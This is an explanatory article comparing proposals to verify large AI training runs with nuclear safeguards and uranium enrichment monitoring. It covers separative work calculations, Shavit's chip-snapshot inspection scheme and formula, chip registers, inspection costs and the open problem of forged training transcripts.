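# Verifying AI training rather than finished models: the comparison with uranium enrichment

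## What nuclear inspectors check: production, material and warheads

In arms control, verification means checking that the parties to an agreement do what they promised. Since 2023, several researchers have proposed verifying agreements about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) by checking training runs, the long computations on thousands of specialised chips that produce AI models. Inspectors would not try to find and count finished models, because a finished model is a file of numbers that anyone who holds it can copy. The proposal is modelled on nuclear inspections, which have monitored uranium enrichment for decades because it is costly, slow and hard to hide.

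Nuclear inspectors do a good deal more than watch enrichment, though. With warheads they have mostly done less than people suppose.

### Enrichment and reprocessing

A nuclear bomb needs a material whose atoms split easily enough to sustain a chain reaction, which in practice means uranium-235 or plutonium. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction by itself. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. The two isotopes (variants of one element) have almost the same chemistry, so enrichment plants separate them using the very small difference in their mass. In the usual method, centrifuges spin uranium hexafluoride gas at 50,000 revolutions a minute or more, the heavier molecules drift outwards, and the slightly enriched gas near the axis passes to the next machine (Holdren 2026, *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian)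 Nuclear Bombs*). Each centrifuge enriches the gas very little, so plants connect hundreds or thousands of them in cascades. Ordinary power reactors use uranium enriched to around 5% uranium-235, while bomb designers prefer more than 90%.

Reactors produce plutonium when some of the uranium-238 in their fuel absorbs neutrons. The plutonium stays in the used fuel until a reprocessing plant separates it. Holdren considers reprocessing more demanding, more dangerous and harder to conceal than enrichment.

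Baker (2023) explains in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* why inspectors concentrate on uranium and plutonium. Getting the material is the hardest step in making a bomb, much harder than design or assembly. Both materials are also fairly rare and emit radiation, which makes them unusually easy to track. However, the civil and military routes use the same machinery. A state can rearrange the centrifuges that make reactor fuel to make bomb material, so the existence of a plant proves little about what its owner intends.

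### How safeguards work

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out the inspections. Under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, almost all states without nuclear weapons have promised not to acquire them. They also accept safeguards, the inspections and accounting the agency uses to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons.

A state first declares how much nuclear material it has, where it is, and the layout of its facilities. Inspectors then check the declaration, often by simple methods. Baker lists counting items, measuring them with tape measures and tipping cans to judge their weight, as well as using radiation detectors, laboratory samples, cameras and seals that reveal tampering. Baker thinks even false declarations help, because a state that has to lie in detail gives inspectors more statements to disprove.

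The accounts themselves depend on a simple sum, the material balance:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 400 kg of uranium, receives 150 kg and ships out 180 kg. It should hold 370 kg, so if inspectors measure 368 kg, 2 kg are unaccounted for. Material sticks in pipes and no instrument is perfect, so the books almost never balance exactly at a plant that handles powders, liquids or gases, and a gap need not mean theft. Inspectors have to judge whether the gap is larger than measurement error can explain. Measurement error is a real weakness of this method at large plants. A reprocessing plant that handled 8 tonnes of plutonium a year with a measurement uncertainty of 1% could show a gap of 80 kg even if nothing had been stolen.

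In the IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary, a "significant quantity" is roughly how much material a state would need before inspectors could no longer rule out a bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. For plutonium it is 8 kg, so the 80 kg above would be ten significant quantities. For highly enriched uranium (20% uranium-235 or more), it is 25 kg of contained uranium-235, or about 28 kg of metal enriched to 90%. For uranium below 20%, it is 75 kg of uranium-235, because the material needs further enrichment first.

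*Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, which draws on earlier work by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, calls these values for plutonium and highly enriched uranium technically indefensible and cites a proposal to cut them about eightfold. That would lower the plutonium value to about 1 kg and make the measurement problem at large plants much worse.

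Inspectors also have to detect a diversion in time. The IAEA estimates how long a state would need to turn each kind of material into finished metal parts for a bomb, assuming it has already built and tested everything else. Plutonium or highly enriched uranium that is already metal takes seven to ten days. Pure compounds such as plutonium oxide take one to three weeks, and material still inside used fuel takes one to three months. Low-enriched uranium takes three to twelve months. Inspectors need to check more often on material that can be converted faster. They also have to guard against a single large removal, small removals that add up to a significant quantity over an accounting period, and tricks such as borrowing material from another site for the day of the inspection. The agency's stated aim is to give credible assurance, which falls short of certainty, and to deter states through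 the risk of early detection.

### Separative work, and where the effort lies

Enrichers measure effort in separative work units. One unit is a kilogram of separative work, which sounds like a weight of uranium but is a measure of how much sorting the plant has done. MIT's *Additional Note on Uranium Enrichment and Separative Work* (2001) gives the standard formula. A plant takes in a mass F of feed and splits it into a mass P of enriched product and a mass W of depleted leftovers, called tails. Write xF, xP and xW for the fraction of uranium-235 in each. Then the separative work S is

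S = P·V(xP) + W·V(xW) − F·V(xF), where V(x) = (2x − 1) · ln(x / (1 − x))

According to the MIT note, S is proportional to the volume of material flowing through an ideal cascade, and so to the energy and capital that the enrichment requires.

Take 1 kg of product at 90%, natural feed at 0.711% and tails at 0.3%. The feed comes first:

F = (0.90 − 0.003) / (0.00711 − 0.003) ≈ 218 kg

That leaves about 217 kg of tails. The values of V are 1.758 for the product, 5.771 for the tails and 4.869 for the feed. Putting them in, before rounding the masses, gives

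S ≈ 1.8 + 1,253.8 − 1,062.6 ≈ 193 units

Suppose the plant stops partway. For each enrichment level, the table shows how much uranium at that level the plant would need to make the final kilogram, and how many of the 193 units it would already have used. The feed and tails are the same throughout.

| Uranium-235 content | Uranium needed for 1 kg at 90% | Work already done | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
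| 0.711% (natural) | 218 kg | 0 | 0% |
| 4% | 24.2 kg | 128 units | 66% |
| 20% | 4.6 kg | 174 units | 90% |
| 60% | 1.5 kg | 188 units | 98% |
| 90% | 1 kg | 193 units | 100% |

Two thirds of the enrichment work is done by the time the uranium reaches 4%, a level suitable for reactor fuel. This is because getting from natural uranium to 4% means discarding about 194 kg of nearly useless material, while the last step from 60% discards half a kilogram (second column).

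Holdren's figures agree. For a 93% product, with natural uranium rounded to 0.7%, he gets 202 units per kilogram, and the plant has done 71% of that work when the uranium reaches 5% and 97% when it reaches 60%. Goldston (2026), in *Iran’s Stockpile of Highly Enriched Uranium*, gives a slightly higher share at 60%. He calculates that Iran spent about 55,330 units on its 440.9 kg of 60% uranium and would need only 564 more to take the stock to 90%, so 99% of the work is done. The small difference comes from the tails, the leftover uranium that the plant discards. The formula gives 564 if the tails are at 20% instead of 0.3%, which wastes some uranium-235 but saves time.

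Inspectors worry about breakout time, the time a violator needs to get from its permitted position to the forbidden result. Producing one significant quantity of 90% enriched uranium takes about 5,400 separative work units from natural uranium, but about 126 from 60% uranium with tails at 0.3%. Goldston estimates that a single cascade of 175 of Iran's more advanced centrifuges, starting from the 60% stock, could make enough for one weapon every 25 days.

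### Stocks count as well as production

Nuclear inspectors verify existing material as well as production, a point that comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons often omit. Iran's 60% uranium would be dangerous even if every centrifuge were switched off, and safeguards would still cover it. Under a comprehensive agreement, the kind that states without nuclear weapons sign, safeguards apply to all nuclear material in a state's peaceful nuclear activities. Uranium therefore stays under safeguards for years after it leaves the enrichment plant. The IAEA explains that safeguards end only in limited cases, such as when the material has been used up, diluted until it has no further nuclear use, or made practically impossible to recover.

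Iran also shows what happens when inspectors lose track of a stock, a problem that monitoring centrifuges would not solve. Inspectors visited Iranian facilities almost daily before the Israeli and American strikes of June 2025, but Iran shut them out afterwards. Financial Express' *Where is Iran’s enriched uranium?* explains that the agency calls the result a "loss of continuity of knowledge", meaning that monitoring has lapsed for so long that inspectors can no longer vouch for the material's location or condition. In November 2026, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026), the agency still could not locate the 440.9 kg, or a further 8,599.6 kg of less enriched material, and could not conclude that no material had been diverted.

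However, safeguards do not cover the military stocks of the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom, which hold most of the world's nuclear weapons and may keep them under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the agency checks material in these five states only in selected facilities that each state has volunteered.

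### Why a limit on production limits a stockpile

Even so, a check on production has real force in the nuclear case, and the reason is physical. Enrichment sorts atoms and does not create them. The MIT note expresses this in two equations, one for all uranium and one for uranium-235:

F = P + W

F·xF = P·xP + W·xW

In the example above, the 218 kg of natural feed contain about 1.55 kg of uranium-235, of which 0.90 kg ends up in the kilogram of product and 0.65 kg in the tails. Even a plant that left no uranium-235 in the tails could not make more than about 1.7 kg of 90% uranium from that feed. Similarly, a reprocessing plant cannot recover more plutonium than the reactor made.

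A state's stockpile of nuclear material can never be larger than what it started with plus what its plants have made and other states have supplied. Moving or stealing material doesn't change the world's total. An inspector who knows the initial stock and can bound later production can therefore bound the whole stockpile without opening any warheads.

To bound how much enriched uranium a plant could produce, inspectors need to know the stocks of uranium available as feed as well as the number of centrifuges. A plant with a capacity of 10,000 separative work units a year can make at most about 52 kg of 90% enriched uranium from natural uranium at 0.3% tails, but some 2,200 kg from a large enough supply of 60% enriched uranium. The bound also covers only the plants inspectors know about, and the agency has at times failed to find undeclared ones.

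Governments have argued for decades over how much past production such a limit should cover. A cutoff treaty would ban the production of fissile material (uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction) for weapons. The UN General Assembly called for negotiations in 1993, and in 1995 the Conference on Disarmament, the negotiating forum in Geneva, agreed to set up a committee. Substantive negotiations have never taken place. The main nuclear powers want the treaty to stop only future production. Pakistan, which has repeatedly blocked the talks, objects that this would preserve its disadvantage against India, and some states without nuclear weapons also want past stocks covered. States also disagree about which uranium should count. An American proposal would include all highly enriched uranium, whereas a Russian one would include only uranium enriched above 90%. The United Nations'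 *First Committee Focuses, in General Debate, on Myriad Challenges* reports that Canada's delegate called for negotiations in October 2024 because production for weapons was increasing.

A production cutoff that excluded existing stocks would still limit how much material a country could have, but nobody outside the country would know exactly what that limit was. To find out, inspectors would have to work out how much the country had made before they arrived.

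### Reconstructing past production

Producing nuclear material leaves traces, and physicists call the study of them nuclear archaeology. In the example above, each kilogram of 90% uranium leaves 217 kg of tails, so one significant quantity leaves about 6 tonnes. An inspector who can weigh and sample the drums of tails can calculate how much enriched uranium was made. In a graphite reactor, neutrons slowly change the isotopes of trace impurities in the graphite, so inspectors can use a sample to estimate how many neutrons passed through and therefore how much plutonium the reactor could have made.

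South Africa is the best-known case in which inspectors checked a real weapons programme this way. It secretly built six nuclear devices from uranium it had enriched itself, then dismantled them and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. It publicly admitted to the weapons in 1993. The agency had to decide whether South Africa had declared all the highly enriched uranium it had made. Inspectors went through years of operating records from the enrichment plant and compared feed, product and tails. The first calculations did not balance, but after studying more closely how the plant had actually run, the agency concluded that the declared amount was consistent with what the plant could have produced.

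"Consistent with" is about as strong as such a finding gets. The inspectors had the original records, access to the sites and a government that wanted to be believed. A larger programme with decades of patchy records would leave more doubt, and in a big arsenal a few per cent of the material can be enough for many bombs.

### Warheads, and agreements between rivals

In arms control, the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, mostly counted the equipment that carries warheads rather than the warheads themselves. Baker describes a series of treaties that limited deployed missiles and bombers and, in some cases, deployed warheads, where "deployed" roughly means ready to launch. The first agreements relied on satellites alone for verification. Later ones added declarations and on-site inspections. At a few missile assembly plants, about 30 foreign monitors lived nearby and checked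 every vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile.

Warheads are harder to verify than missile silos, because a silo is visible in satellite photographs while a warhead is small enough to fit in a van. Warhead designs are also among a state's most closely guarded secrets, and an instrument that can prove an object is a real warhead may also reveal how it works. To work around this problem, START I, signed in 1991, assigned a number of warheads to each type of missile. New START, in force from 2011, let inspectors count the objects on the nose of a selected missile, under covers that hid their shape. Neither treaty limited warheads in storage.

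New START's limits lapsed on 5 February 2026 with nothing to replace them, as South Africa's foreign minister noted in a speech to the Conference on Disarmament (Lamola (2026), in *2026 High-Level Segment of the Conference on Disarmament*). Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) cites the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's estimate of 12,241 warheads worldwide in January 2025, but no inspector has ever counted them.

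Panda and McKeon (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, complain that writers on AI move too freely between nuclear safeguards and arms control. Under safeguards, on their account, an international agency checks that a state's civil nuclear programme is civil and tries to detect the diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material in time. In arms control, states agree on a protocol with each other and then judge whether the other side's behaviour fits it. These protocols have no general form. The treaty on intermediate-range missiles allowed very intrusive inspections, while the network that monitors for nuclear tests works entirely from a distance. Panda and McKeon find that AI writers usually have the safeguards model in mind when they discuss computing.

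The distinction matters because the countries that need an AI agreement may be rivals. The United States and China would be more like the Cold War powers than like a non-nuclear state opening its reactors to IAEA inspectors. Each would have secrets to protect from the other, and neither has accepted the obligations that give the IAEA its access in most countries. Panda and McKeon add that domestic and international politics have obstructed nuclear verification more than technology has, and they expect the same for AI. Baker is more hopeful, and thinks that with enough preparation, the foreseeable difficulties of verifying large-scale AI training would be no worse than ones that nuclear negotiators managed.

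### Training, weights, fine-tuning and inference

A modern AI model is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights, which start out random. During training, a computer has the model predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a stretch of text, measures the error, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. Over trillions of tokens, the model learns to predict well and picks up skills such as translation and programming in the process.

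Training runs are usually measured by the number of arithmetic operations they use, or FLOP. For language models, a common rule of thumb is six operations per weight per token. A model with 70 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens of training text therefore needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, performs perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, so one chip would need about 500 years and ten thousand chips would need between two and three weeks. The largest runs are many times bigger. Training is compared with enrichment because of this concentration of chips, electricity and time. Proposals for AI agreements often set a FLOP threshold above which a rule applies.

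The product is 70 billion weights, which at two bytes each fill 140 gigabytes and fit on a pocket-sized drive. Some developers keep their weights secret, while others publish them as open-weight models that anyone may download.

Developers can continue training a model after the main run. This is called fine-tuning, and it usually uses a much smaller and more specialised set of examples. Fine-tuning the model above on 100 million tokens would take about 1/150,000 of the computation used to train it originally. In distillation, a developer trains one model on another's outputs so that it acquires some of the other's abilities.

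Inference means using a finished model to produce outputs. The weights stay fixed, and each token takes roughly two operations per weight, or about 140 billion operations for the same model. A single server with a few AI chips is easily enough for that, but a service with millions of users needs many thousands of chips, often of the same kind used for training.

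## The case for verifying the training run

The case for verifying training starts from the fact that a model's weights fit on a pocket-sized drive, but a developer needs thousands of chips and several weeks to produce them.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) works out how such verification might operate. (Chinchilla is a 2022 language model that Shavit uses as a yardstick for size.) Shavit concedes that someone who trains a model in breach of an agreement can copy its weights unnoticed and run it on ordinary gaming graphics cards. To stop them, a government would have to police what people do on their own computers, which he considers ethically unacceptable. He therefore focuses on how dangerous models are created.

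Supporters argue that the most capable models, and so probably the most dangerous ones, come from the largest training runs, which need thousands of specialised chips working together for weeks or months. Very few companies can make these chips, so governments can find out how many exist and who bought them. Inspectors can then check whether the owners have used them for a forbidden run. If nobody carries out the run, the weights never exist, so nobody has to track copies of them.

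That conclusion is attractive because the verifier needs to know nothing about drives, servers or downloads. But verifying training runs only helps with models that nobody has trained yet, much as a cutoff treaty that excluded existing stocks would only stop future production. The claim about size is also open to dispute. Shavit reports that researchers disagree intensely about whether the best models will keep needing the largest runs, and he notes that developers can often achieve one narrow skill with much less computation.

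The claim about chips is better supported. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) compares chips with the other inputs to a model, data and algorithms. Data and algorithms are information, so people can share them as easily as they share weights, whereas chips are physical objects that a seller can refuse to supply and an inspector can count. A large cluster also needs a building and a power supply that are difficult to hide. Engineers can measure how much computing a set of chips can do, so an agreement can set a definite limit on it.

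The supply chain for AI chips is also narrow. According to Shavit, fewer than two dozen factories in the world could make chips at the 14-nanometre scale or below in 2023, the class that efficient AI training requires. Sastry and colleagues compare this with the trade in nuclear equipment, where each item on the control list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting states, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Some steps in making advanced chips, by contrast, depend on a single company. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, thinks that reports from six companies would be enough to start a register of advanced AI chips: Nvidia, which designs the chips; TSMC, which manufactures them; and the technology companies Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.

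### Chips as centrifuges

Sastry and colleagues compare AI with uranium in two ways that do not quite match. In their diagram, miners turn ore into yellowcake (concentrated uranium), and enrichment turns yellowcake into low-enriched or highly enriched uranium. Likewise, factories turn raw materials into chips, and training turns chips into a model below or above some level of capability. But as they also point out, chips are the machines that do the training, not the material it transforms, so a chip corresponds to a centrifuge and a data centre to an enrichment plant.

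| Uranium | AI, in the diagram | AI, in the closer comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Material to be enriched | Chips | Training data |
| Centrifuge | (not shown) | Chip |
| Enrichment plant | (not shown) | Data centre |
| Enrichment | Training | Training |
| Low-enriched or highly enriched uranium | Model below or above a level of capability | The same |

The comparison with enrichment works well for capacity, because a country's chips limit how fast it can train a forbidden model, just as its centrifuges limit how fast it can make bomb material. An enrichment plant can do only so many separative work units a year, and a set of chips can do only so many operations. A million H100s at their theoretical maximum of about 10¹⁵ operations a second could perform at most 2.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 30 days. Chips also have a breakout time, which is how long they would need to complete a forbidden run. At a more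 realistic 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, 100,000 H100s would need about 145 days for a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and a million would need about two weeks.

The comparison with uranium enrichment works badly for accounting. A data centre takes in data and produces weights, both of which are information, so inspectors have no material balance to check. They would have to rely on the machines and on records of what the machines did. Baker adds, in an appendix on the analogy, that enrichment plants release tiny particles that inspectors can find and analyse, while data centres release nothing comparable. Chips are also not radioactive, so border guards would have more trouble finding smuggled chips than smuggled nuclear material.

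Enriched uranium also has fairly few uses, and its enrichment level is a strong clue to which one the owner intends. A capable model can do many things, and Shavit stresses that the same hardware trains both helpful and harmful models. An agreement that did more than cap the size of training runs would need some way to examine what happens during them.

In 2023 various academics, companies and public figures, including the UN Secretary-General, called for an "IAEA for AI", and critics replied that AI, unlike nuclear material, is intangible software. Belfield uses the comparison with uranium enrichment to answer them. He accepts that the finished model is intangible, but not that the process of making one is. He expected that by 2030 a leading training run could reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's. It would occupy tens of millions of H100s or their equivalent and draw 5 gigawatts,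 about as much electricity as a city of a million people. He argues that inspectors could monitor such an installation as they monitor centrifuges.

He also borrows from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts exports of nuclear material and equipment to states that do not accept safeguards. Under his "Secure Chips Agreement", members would sell large quantities of the most advanced chips only to countries that an international AI agency had found compliant. Chips suit this kind of pressure because they go out of date within a few years, so a state that relied on a stockpile would soon fall behind, whereas highly enriched uranium can be stored for decades.

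This would give countries a reason to let inspectors in, which a purely technical scheme does not. But Belfield thinks the agency would more likely consist of the United States and its allies, without China, because of American export controls, fears of Chinese espionage and hostility between the two countries. That would weaken the plan, because inspections would leave out one of the rivals whose mutual suspicion makes verification necessary. Belfield also says the plan would lose much of its appeal if more computation stopped producing better models, or if better algorithms or training spread over many sites made large clusters unnecessary.

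### Snapshots, transcripts and an inventory

Shavit's scheme combines records on the chip, records kept by the developer and a register of chips. At random moments, each chip's firmware (its built-in control software) saves a snapshot of the weights in the chip's memory and records a hash, a short digital fingerprint of the snapshot. The developer keeps a transcript of each training run, with the data in order, the settings, and copies of the weights at intervals. When inspectors find a hash on a chip, the developer must supply the transcript of the run behind it, and the two sides check that this training would have produced those weights. The inspectors can then establish how much computation the run used, what kind of data went into it and how the model performs on agreed tests. An international register records who owns each advanced chip from the factory onwards, so that nobody can train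 on chips unknown to the inspectors.

Inspectors would still have to examine some chips in person, because a government with unlimited access to its own chips can probably defeat their electronic protections and make them send false reports. Most such attacks damage the chip physically, and Shavit expects a careful inspection to reveal the damage. The inspectors would choose chips at random, check their serial numbers, read the logs and look for signs of tampering. Developers who did not want foreigners in their data centres could send the selected chips to a neutral site. Inspectors would not need to examine every chip, since one chip with evidence of a forbidden run is enough to expose it.

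Shavit acknowledges gaps in the scheme. Companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips by 2023, many without the necessary security features, and some of the owners are now hard to find. Scientists also use AI chips for work such as climate modelling, which the firmware cannot easily distinguish from training. Until someone solves that problem, some chips would have to be exempt, and the guarantee would not cover them.

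### How many chips to inspect

Shavit calls the party that checks the verifier and the party that has to show compliance the prover. His formula gives the number of chips that the verifier must inspect in each inspection period:

s ≥ [ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − (H / (a·T·C)) · (1 − e^(−f·Tm)))] · (Tm / T)

The symbols are:

- s, the number of chips to inspect in each period
- p, the desired probability of catching a forbidden run
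- H, the threshold in FLOP
- a, the FLOP that one chip can perform in a day
- T, the length of the run in days (strictly, of the part beyond the threshold)
- C, the number of chips the prover owns
- f, the average number of snapshots each chip saves per day
- Tm, the length of an inspection period in days

To perform H FLOP in T days, the prover needs at least H/(a·T) chips, so a chip the verifier picks at random is one of them with probability H/(a·T·C). The probability that such a chip saved at least one snapshot during the inspection period is 1 − e^(−f·Tm). Multiplying these two probabilities gives q, the chance that a single inspection finds evidence. All s inspections miss with probability (1 − q)^s. Setting this equal to 1 − p and solving for s gives the part in square brackets. The factor Tm/T accounts for a long run passing through several inspection periods, each of which gives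 the verifier another chance to find evidence.

The formula covers only runs of at least twice the threshold of H FLOP. A snapshot from the first H FLOP is not evidence of a violation, because the prover could have stopped there and stayed within the rules. A run that ends just past the threshold leaves very little time for a chip to save a snapshot that would show a violation. If the run continues for another H FLOP, every snapshot from that second stretch is evidence of a violation.

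Take a prover with a million H100s, a 30-day run, a 30-day inspection period, 0.1 snapshots per chip per day and a desired detection probability of 90%. Shavit assumes that an H100 performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ a day. For a threshold of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the run needs

H / (a·T) = 5 × 10²⁶ / (8.64 × 10¹⁹ × 30) ≈ 193,000 chips

This is 19.3% of the million. On average each chip saves three snapshots in 30 days, so the chance that it has saved at least one is 1 − e⁻³, or 95%. That makes q about 18.3%, and

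s ≥ ln(0.1) / ln(1 − 0.183) ≈ 11.4

The verifier has to inspect 12 chips a month out of a million. For a threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP, it has to inspect about 6,300. The table gives some values in between.

| Threshold (FLOP) | Chips needed for the run | Chance that one inspection finds evidence | Chips to inspect each month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁶ | 193,000 | 18% | 12 |
| 10²⁶ | 38,600 | 3.7% | 62 |
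| 10²⁵ | 3,860 | 0.37% | 627 |
| 10²⁴ | 386 | 0.037% | 6,280 |

Smaller runs are harder to catch because they occupy fewer of the chips. When q is small, the verifier needs about 2.3/q inspections for a 90% chance of catching the run, so a run a tenth of the size takes ten times as many. The number of inspections also rises if the run stays the same size and the prover buys more chips. With ten million H100s, a threshold of 10²⁶ would require about as many inspections as 10²⁵ does in the table.

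A verifier who wants the guarantee to start at exactly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP can put half that figure into the formula, but will then need 24 inspections a month. However, Shavit assumes a high chip speed, which reduces the number of chips a cheat would need. At the more realistic speed of 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, the run in the first row would need about 482,000 chips, and four inspections would be enough.

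Shavit finds that using fewer chips for longer raises a cheat's chance of escaping detection by less than 5%. If the cheat uses half as many chips for twice as long, each inspection is half as likely to find one, but the verifier has time for twice as many inspections. Pooling chips across companies is a more serious problem. A government could make several companies each contribute a few chips to the same run, so that no single company's share looked large. The verifier would then have to treat all the chips in the country, or in the world, as one stock, which for smaller runs means many more inspections.

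The formula gives a 90% chance of catching the run within one inspection period after it ends, by which time the weights exist and someone may have copied them. This will deter the kind of prover Shavit has in mind, who wants above all to appear compliant, but not one who is willing to be found out a few weeks later. Shavit proposes setting H at a fraction of the real threshold and inspecting continuously, so that inspectors find the evidence while the run is still going. Setting H at a quarter of the threshold takes roughly four times as many inspections, which for the very largest runs is still only a few dozen chips a month.

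### Keeping count of the chips

The formula assumes the verifier knows C. If the prover has another million chips in an undeclared building, inspecting the first million will reveal nothing about them.

Baker describes how inspectors could keep track of chips, mostly with methods from nuclear verification. To supply a secret data centre, someone must under-report what a known factory produces, hide extra machines in it, build a secret factory, or divert chips after they leave. Baker suggests detecting false production figures with sensors on the chip-making machines, checks on the factory's purchases of materials, and monitors at its gates. Satellites and sales records could reveal a secret factory. Inspectors could detect diversion by choosing serial numbers at random and checking that the data centre still has those chips. They could also watch old chips being destroyed, in case the owner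 falsely claims to have melted them down.

Baker counts at least five layers of defence against large secret stocks of chips and three against tampering with chips at known sites. He estimates that some of these layers could catch at least 90% of attempts, based on how similar methods have performed on nuclear material and missiles. He offers the design to show that such accounting is possible. The design works much better for chips that inspectors have followed since they left the factory than for chips already spread around the world when the agreement begins.

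### What inspections might cost

Shavit estimates that about 232 inspectors could check enough AI chips worldwide to have a 90% chance of catching a training run of about 10²⁵ FLOP within 30 days of its end. He assumes that the world has 10 million AI chips, more than five times his figure for 2022, and that each is three times as fast as an H100. Inspectors would then need to make about 232,000 chip inspections a year. He supposes that one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, especially if owners bring them to a central place. For comparison, the IAEA had 280 active inspectors in 2021.

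The estimate scales with its inputs. With 100 million chips instead of 10 million, the world would need about 2,300 inspectors. With a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP and the original 10 million chips, it would need 23. The ratio of 1,000 chips per inspector is a guess, since nobody had yet done the job.

Baker instead compares the burden of inspection with what states already accept from the IAEA. He assumes that a serious violation would take between 10,000 and 100,000 chips running for a year. (Ten thousand H100s at full speed could do about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in that time.) He also makes the pessimistic assumption that these chips could be hidden among 2.5 billion worldwide. Inspectors would then need to examine between 58,000 and 580,000 chips a year for a 90% chance of detection. The IAEA checks about 25,000 seals a year and, by Baker's estimate, around 140,000 other items, so 580,000 chips would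 be about three and a half times its workload.

Baker also estimates what the interruptions would cost. If each inspection put 100 chips out of use for a day, and AI chips produced the entire output of the world economy (a deliberately absurd assumption), the loss would be 0.006% of world output, compared with about 0.002% for interruptions to nuclear plants. He warns that these calculations are extremely rough, but they suggest that the number of inspections is unlikely to make the scheme too expensive, at least if the rules apply only to very large runs.

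Neither estimate includes the cost of checking transcripts. Developers would have to store copies of the weights from many points in each run, and one copy can take up terabytes. They would lose some computing time whenever a chip stopped to save a snapshot, and the verifier would need computers to repeat parts of the training. Shavit expects these costs to grow in proportion to the developer's total computing. He thinks developers could tolerate a 1% overhead much more easily than a 20% one, but he does not claim to know which figure is more accurate.

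### Can a developer fake a transcript?

The inspections are useless if a developer can train a forbidden model and hand over a convincing transcript of a harmless one. Preventing this is the least developed part of the scheme.

The verifier could in theory repeat the whole run and compare the weights, but that would cost as much as the original training. It would also fail for a technical reason, since tiny differences between chips make two runs with the same data drift slowly apart. Shavit builds instead on an idea called proof of learning, which other researchers had devised to settle who owns a model. The developer saves the weights every k steps. The verifier picks a few of these saved copies, repeats only the k steps that follow each one, and checks that the result is close to the next copy:

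‖W(i+k) − W′(i+k)‖ < ε

Here W(i+k) is the developer's saved copy, W′(i+k) is the verifier's result after repeating the k steps from W(i), and ε is a small allowance for drift.

Other researchers soon found ways to cheat the original version of this test. Shavit needs a stronger one, because the forger in arms control is the developer, not an outsider who never saw the training, as in an ownership dispute. The developer has the true transcript to work from and may be willing to use more computing power on the forgery than on the model. Shavit leaves a secure method as an open problem and says there may be a long way to go.

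He does suggest some ways to make forgery harder. A developer might disguise one huge run as a series of small ones, each starting where the last ended, so the rules could require every run to start from random weights that the verifier can reproduce. Developers could also commit to their data before training by recording a hash of it on the chips, which would prevent them from inventing a false history later to fit a snapshot. This works less well when a model learns from its own attempts at a task, because some of the data is generated during the run. Verifiers could also keep some of their tests secret, as the IAEA does, so that a forger would not know which ones to prepare for.

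Developers would also want to keep their data and weights secret. Shavit proposes a "trusted cluster", a set of chips that has no outside connection and that both sides have judged safe. The developer loads the real transcript there, the cluster runs the agreed checks, and the verifier learns only whether the training run passed. Two rival governments would have to agree on hardware that neither could secretly alter, and Shavit admits that maintaining such clusters could be difficult.

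### Lessons from nuclear verification

Baker claims that preparation would make AI verification manageable. He counts a difficulty as manageable if one at least as great was faced by a nuclear verification system that states adopted and that worked.

He applies the test first to secrecy. AI companies and governments would worry that inspectors might steal designs or look for weaknesses to exploit later. But nearly all states have told the IAEA where their civil nuclear plants are, and the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where they kept their nuclear weapons. IAEA inspectors have also worked near centrifuges whose design was secret.

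Law and custom are another obstacle, because AI inspections have few precedents. Baker advises starting small. The IAEA's first safeguards covered only research and experimental reactors, and the agency didn't begin looking seriously for undeclared sites until the 1990s. Governments would once have considered unannounced inspections, which are now routine, an intolerable breach of sovereignty. American and Soviet inspectors similarly began with medium-range missiles before turning to the long-range ones that mattered more.

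A failure led to the biggest improvement in nuclear safeguards. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq had come close to making a nuclear weapon, partly in buildings next to ones they had been visiting. The safeguards agreement of the time concentrated on declared facilities and gave inspectors little power to search for others. States responded with the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that requires more information and allows wider access. Baker concludes that an early AI verification system should be easy to strengthen, since treaty changes that needed ratification took years longer than changes the IAEA could make under its existing powers.

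Baker finds no known major failure in the strongest nuclear verification systems. No state has tried to divert a significant quantity of material from a plant under comprehensive safeguards. This is encouraging, but few states have tested the strongest systems. Iran is the only country known to have pursued a weapons programme while applying the Additional Protocol. The IAEA discovered that Iran had carried out undeclared work but could not establish the details.

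Much of Baker's conclusion depends on the preparations he recommends. He wants a first, incomplete inspection system that states can later extend, an approach with historical support. He also wants ways of checking chips that are secure, affordable and protective of secrets, which is the problem Shavit left open. Rival states have sometimes let inspectors near their most sensitive nuclear equipment, but this does not establish that a reliable test for training transcripts exists. Baker notes that nuclear inspectors never had to judge compliance from software or computer hardware. He also concedes that governments in 2023 were probably less willing to pay for AI verification than for nuclear verification, because they had seen what nuclear weapons could do.

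### What exists so far

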